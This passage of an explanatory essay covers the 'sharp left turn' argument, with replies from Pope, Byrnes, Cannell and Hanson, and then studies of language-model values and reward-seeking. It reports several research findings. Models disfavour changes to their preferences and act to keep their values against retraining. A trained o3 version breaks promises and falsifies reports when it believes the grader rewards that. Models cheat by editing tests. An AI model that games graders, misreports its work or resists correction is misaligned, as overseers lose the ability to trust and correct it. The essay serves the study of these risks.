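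Greater ability can also undo safeguards that used to work. Suppose developers have trained an AI to let them switch it off. Once it reasons well enough, it can work out that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal it has, which gives it a reason to resist. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities generalize far beyond training but its alignment does not.

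Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including the copies carried by relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this was enough to pass on their genes. When humans became intelligent enough to understand fitness, they could have adopted it as their goal, but instead they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. If people wanted fitness for its own sake, men would bid their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors.

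In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument with the example of sucralose. A taste for sweetness once led people to energy-rich food, and it now leads them to buy a sweetener with almost no energy. They expect an AI that seems obedient while it is weak to invent "its own sucralose version of subservience" if it gains the power to do so.

Soares said in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions would not be reassuring, because an AI can understand a value without having it. So much of the evidence available before the turn cannot count against the theory, and he admits that this is inconvenient.

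### Pope's reply

Pope thinks that humans shot ahead of other animals for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans found a way around this by teaching their children. To estimate how much difference that made, Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to

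2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

while evolution makes only one. If people pass on just 1 in 10,000 of the things they learn, culture still accumulates about 120,000 updates per generation, so it runs roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

These inputs are guesses, and a moment of learning may carry more or less information than a round of selection. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, culture would still be a thousand times faster, so the explanation holds up well.

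AI training has no such gap to close. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, which starts by learning from humanity's accumulated writing, rather than training millions of small models and deleting what each one learned. Each leading model also uses far more computing power than its predecessor, so even if it could inherit everything the predecessor learned, the gain would be modest compared with what culture gave humans.

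Pope also rejects the lesson that Soares draws from condoms. Soares's story resembles a familiar failure in machine learning, in which a system learns in one environment and then misbehaves in another. But people today learned their values in the modern world, with roughly the same reward circuitry as their ancestors. Modern humans and their ancestors are therefore like two systems trained on different data, rather than one system moved to a new environment. Also, the brain's reward circuitry never contained a signal for genetic fitness itself, whereas AI developers can reward the conduct they want.

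This breaks the usual form of the analogy, but a reward system that gave good results in one training run may still not give them in the next, because the same innate human drives produced very different values when the surroundings changed. An AI that keeps learning after its release could have the same problem.

Pope accepts that AI could improve suddenly if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data. Pope considers the second route riskier because feedback loops in the data could move a system away from human values, but expects existing alignment techniques to mostly carry over. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objected that, on Pope's own account, humans made their leap through these same mechanisms. Pope answers that neither route would start a learning process thousands of times faster than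 the one before it. That is a reason to expect a smaller jump, though it could still be dangerous.

### A designer who is still surprised

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and uses a story instead. In the story, a demigod called Ev designs the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and carefully chosen innate drives, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sugary food. She tests the design in Africa, where it works, and then leaves the humans alone until 2025.

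Ev deliberately chose her creations' drives, but when she comes back she is surprised to find ice cream, astrology and people who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some of her creations dislike the hunger drive she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. Ev stands for AI programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training, so Pope's complaint about evolution no longer applies.

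Humans themselves caused most of what surprised Ev. They generated ideas, kept the ones that made sense and built on them, which created options that had not existed when she tested her design. Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture explains how people pass ideas on but neglects how they pick out the good ones. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no outside help.

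How much this matters for AI depends on whether people stay involved in the discoveries. If they are involved at every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, and the AI's alignment can keep up with its abilities. An AI that makes many discoveries on its own may find new ways to satisfy its drives that nobody thought to forbid. Byrnes expects developers to build such an AI eventually, and he leans towards pessimism but isn't certain of disaster.

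Developers have advantages over Ev. They can supervise their systems and try to understand their internal workings, whereas she was away for 100,000 years. One reader of Byrnes's essay added that language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and many accounts of how people felt about what others did to them, which are a far more detailed guide to human wishes than hunger and pain. Byrnes replied that observing today's models cannot show whether their good behavior would survive a long period of autonomous discovery.

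In January 2025, Byrnes noted that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI systems did so in 2026, so AI can now go well beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics. But a computer program can check a formal proof with complete reliability, and Byrnes was mainly concerned with fields that have no such checker, such as moral philosophy, law and military strategy. Mathematicians developed good judgment about which ideas were promising long before they had proof-checking software. The 2026 proofs make it more plausible that AI can acquire similar judgment, but they don't show that it has in ethics, where no test may ever reveal a mistaken conclusion.

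### Separating the claims

A sharp left turn is really several predictions at once. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated them in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022):

- An AI's capabilities generalize to many new domains. Optionally, this happens in all of them at the same time, or in a sudden jump.
- Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition.
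- People cannot prevent or fix this, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and make too little progress.

Pope's arithmetic is mainly evidence against a sudden jump, but the concern about AI doesn't depend on one. Byrnes expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years and still fears that people will waste that time. The condom example is relevant to whether alignment techniques fail, which is the most important part of the disagreement.

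Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that an AI's alignment will probably extend to new situations better than its capabilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI systems trained on human feedback, the part that scores the answers is often a small addition to a much larger model. An AI that is unsure whether people would like an outcome can also treat it as bad to be safe, while uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such simple remedy. Byrnes gives the example of people who have no idea how to make a super-plague but are still firmly against making one.

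This is good evidence that AI systems can understand human values, but neither Soares nor *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* denies that. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that relies partly on habit and partly on planning, and warns that an AI optimizing directly against a model of human approval may find that model's mistakes. In an early experiment described in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AI made little difference in realistic tests.

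### Whether humans failed evolution at all

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from Soares about human history. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) points out that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of genes. People have had devices like condoms for at least 5,000 years, and the human population grew anyway. Cannell argues that if intelligence regularly led creatures to stop wanting what keeps them reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, but we have found none.

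Critics replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. A gene that helps its carriers have slightly more children than non-carriers, but makes the whole species slightly less fertile, will spread even if it eventually drives the species to extinction. By this standard, people who could have six children and choose to have one are failing, however many humans there are.

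Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024) takes a broader view, in which selection favours whatever tends to keep existing. Humans might one day spread through the galaxy, which would be a spectacular success by that standard. But survival is useful for almost any goal, as one commenter observed, so humans' pursuit of it is weak evidence that they share the "goal" of the process that made them. An AI that succeeded in the same sense would be very good at preserving itself, which is not what its developers want.

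The dispute has no clear answer because natural selection had no intentions for humans to follow. If future people replaced their DNA with a sturdier synthetic molecule, we could not determine from past selection whether that counted as success. AI developers do have intentions and need the AI to act on them, so Cannell's count of human genes should give them only limited reassurance.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) thinks the argument proves far too much. If training or selection makes a mind's later desires unpredictable, and powerful beings with unpredictable desires will probably kill everyone weaker, then we should fear our own descendants too, because culture will change them as surely as training changes an AI. Some reply that AI will change faster or is more pliable than people, but Hanson finds neither difference very persuasive.

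Hanson also suspects that past training tells us something about later desires. In a discussion of the essay, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave humans a rough detector for useful food, and something was bound to come along that set it off more strongly. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasticism in the same way. Both points seem right. Developers may be able to foresee that a crude reward will misfire but not what goals an AI will end up with.

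Unless our descendants rebuild their own minds, they will share our brain architecture and social instincts, whereas an AI will not. This difference is a better reply to Hanson than speed, and it is also the reply that applies to enhanced humans. Byrnes raises the possibility of giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and then accepting whatever they come to want, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next, but doesn't think current training methods would produce such AIs by default.

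## Experiments on the values of language models

Language models offer some evidence about how values change as ability grows, because developers keep making them more capable and researchers can put the same questions to each version. In these studies, a model's "values" are regular patterns in the choices it states or in how it behaves, which is a weaker sense than the usual one. A model may pick the honest option on a questionnaire and still deceive its supervisor during a programming task.

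A new model differs from its predecessor in training data and in the behavior its developers rewarded, as well as in ability. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 is therefore more like comparing two generations of people than following one person through life, and any difference in their values may not come from greater intelligence.

### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

The usual method is forced choice. Researchers describe two states of the world and the model has to answer "A" or "B". Suppose the outcomes are a cure for malaria, a new museum and a pet parrot, and researchers ask about each pair 20 times, swapping the order half the time because models can favour whichever option comes first. The model picks the cure over the museum 16 times, the museum over the parrot 15 times and the cure over the parrot 19 times. To turn these counts into a scale, researchers give each outcome an average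 utility μ and a spread σ, and assume that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If we choose units that make the bottom of the fraction 1, the museum sits 0.67 above the parrot and the cure 0.84 above the museum. The cure is then 1.51 above the parrot, which predicts that the model will choose it 93 percent of the time, close to the 19 out of 20 observed. If the model had usually chosen the parrot over the cure instead, its choices would have formed a cycle, and no scale could fit all three. A model that answered by flipping coins would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

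In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of triples, and a fitted scale predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models also named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time when they answered freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire.

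No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that training produces unintended preferences. But the exchange rate comes from curves fitted to many hypothetical choices, and the study did not test whether GPT-4o would act on it.

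Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models more strongly disfavoured reversals of their strongest preferences. This is what we would expect if models try to preserve their goals, but they could also have learned to state this dislike from human writing, where fear of brainwashing is common. Other experiments examined behaviour and found that models sometimes act to keep their present values when told that training will remove them.

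### Whether the ranking extends to new options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. A model with real preferences should apply them to new cases too. If it prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and then checked the results. They compared every version 20 times with each of 30 other outcomes. A better version should never win less often than a worse one. For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent would pass this test, but they would fail if the 65 were 45.

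On average, only 59.5 percent of the series passed, even though the models picked the better version 97 percent of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. A model could therefore prefer outcome A to outcome B, and an improved version of A to A itself, yet prefer B to the improved version.

Greater ability did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60 percent. Time to reason before answering raised the score in five of the six models tested both ways:

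| Model | Series that passed, without → with reasoning | Series with a detectable trend, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

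The pass mark is a strange measure, though, because one lost comparison out of 20 can make a series fail, while a completely flat series passes. If every version of the parrot loses to the malaria cure every time, the model passes even though its answers give no evidence that it distinguishes between the parrots. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat series. Reasoning also reduced the share of series with a detectable trend in all six models, so part of its benefit may come from more decisive answers rather than better-ordered ones.

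The two studies can both be right because Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices among fixed options fit one ranking, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds when the options change. Ajayi and colleagues also covered only 16 model configurations, six of them versions of GPT-5.4, which is too few to rule out a benefit from scale. Developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so size is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

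Still, the newer results weaken the case that scale gives models a single goal like the one in the cheesecake argument. They fit better with shard theory, which predicts that different influences govern choices in different contexts. But a system that had no values and merely reproduced the disagreements in human writing could give the same inconsistent answers.

The values a model expresses also depend on the form of the question. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave everyday moral dilemmas to models from five families. They inferred each model's priorities once from its short decisions and again from longer answers, in which it had to put its most important arguments first. The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly. Training the models as assistants improved the match a little. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers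 adjusted during training), so larger ones may be more consistent. But if a model's short answers don't predict its longer ones well, they probably don't predict its actions well either.

### What changes between generations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Have Values?*, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, mapped the answers onto Schwartz's ten values, and compared them with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The people varied widely, while the leading models clustered together outside the human range. Most of them were closest to the rarest of five human types, which made up 10.5 percent of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

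Zhang and colleagues also report that values converge as models advance, with answers growing more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and in two other model families. But in their own figures for recent models, the spread of answers widened from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The narrowing they describe may mostly reflect the difference between GPT-2, which had not been trained to answer questions, and the later assistants.

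Much of the change in values comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that has learned from text into an assistant. A comparison of models before and after this stage showed that it made their answers less varied and shifted the average answer. The direction of the shift depended on the developer. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average. Early Llama models moved in a rather different direction, though later ones came closer to the human average.

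This makes agreement between models weak evidence for the "natural attractor" that davidad once believed in. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences were more alike, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Companies that train on much the same text and reward the same agreeable manner would get similar models whether or not moral truth exists.

When Zhang and colleagues added social or economic pressure to the questions, the models' answers about power, stimulation and pleasure shifted most, while their answers about universalism and benevolence hardly changed. That stability is mildly encouraging, but these may just be the values that developers train most heavily.

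### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) tested a modest form of self-modification, in which six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it and began another round or declared that it had finished. The model had no assigned goal in some runs, the task of making itself happier in others, and the task of making itself better in the rest. Stroganov ran each combination of model and goal three times, for 54 runs in all. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds, and Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

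Honesty, clarity and curiosity lasted best. Judging by the first and last prompts, each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. No model wrote deception or power-seeking into its prompt as a value. Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that an AI might delete its curiosity as obsolete, but here curiosity usually survived, at least as a word in the prompt.

The prompts between the first and last were less steady. Stroganov tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one of these groups disappeared from the prompt at some point. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer had any words for helpfulness, but the model may still have been helpful.

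The wording of a model's prompt is a poor measure of its behavior. GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt and described great progress in its reasons for the changes. Stroganov then had the model compare answers produced under 20 of the old prompts and their replacements, without knowing which was which. It found no reliable difference for any pair. A model could also keep the word "honesty" in its prompt while behaving less honestly, and the experiment would not have detected the change.

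The models' underlying networks never changed either, so the same network wrote every version and could keep returning to whatever it already tended to write. The process also didn't make the models much more capable. In blind comparisons, a model's first self-written prompt produced better answers than no prompt in only 9 of 16 cases. The runs show that repeated self-revision doesn't always disrupt a model's stated values, but Soares is concerned about a system that becomes far more capable as it revises itself.

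### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Reinforcement learning makes models more capable. A model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. But this risks teaching the model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want, a problem researchers call reward-seeking. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because both motives produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

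Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what models believed. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the style, then

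gap = R(grader wants it, users do not) − R(users want it, grader does not)

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to prefer one. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. If later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, every gap should have widened, so better absorption probably does not fully explain the growth.

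A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. With the early version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. With the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. A test in which the model could falsify reports produced the same pattern.

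The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would earn a high score. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. It is also some evidence against the view that AI will follow the human pattern in shard theory, in which people don't end up pursuing reward itself.

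Shard theory has a partial answer. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that can vary with context, and their results varied across the four main sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear in two sets, and smaller and less certain in the other two. A learned influence that is active mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise would be a kind of shard, though not one that the model's developers wanted. The experiment also cannot show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

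The trend also calls for caution because it comes from one training run and the tasks were mostly short and simple. Training on false documents may have altered more than the intended beliefs. The model's ability and its exposure to graders rose together, so the study cannot show that intelligence itself changed the model's priorities. Some evidence suggests that the training changed them instead. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, this version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

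More capable models released in 2026 behave in related ways. According to evidence collected by Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organization METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training scores, which suggests that the model had been using that representation to score well.
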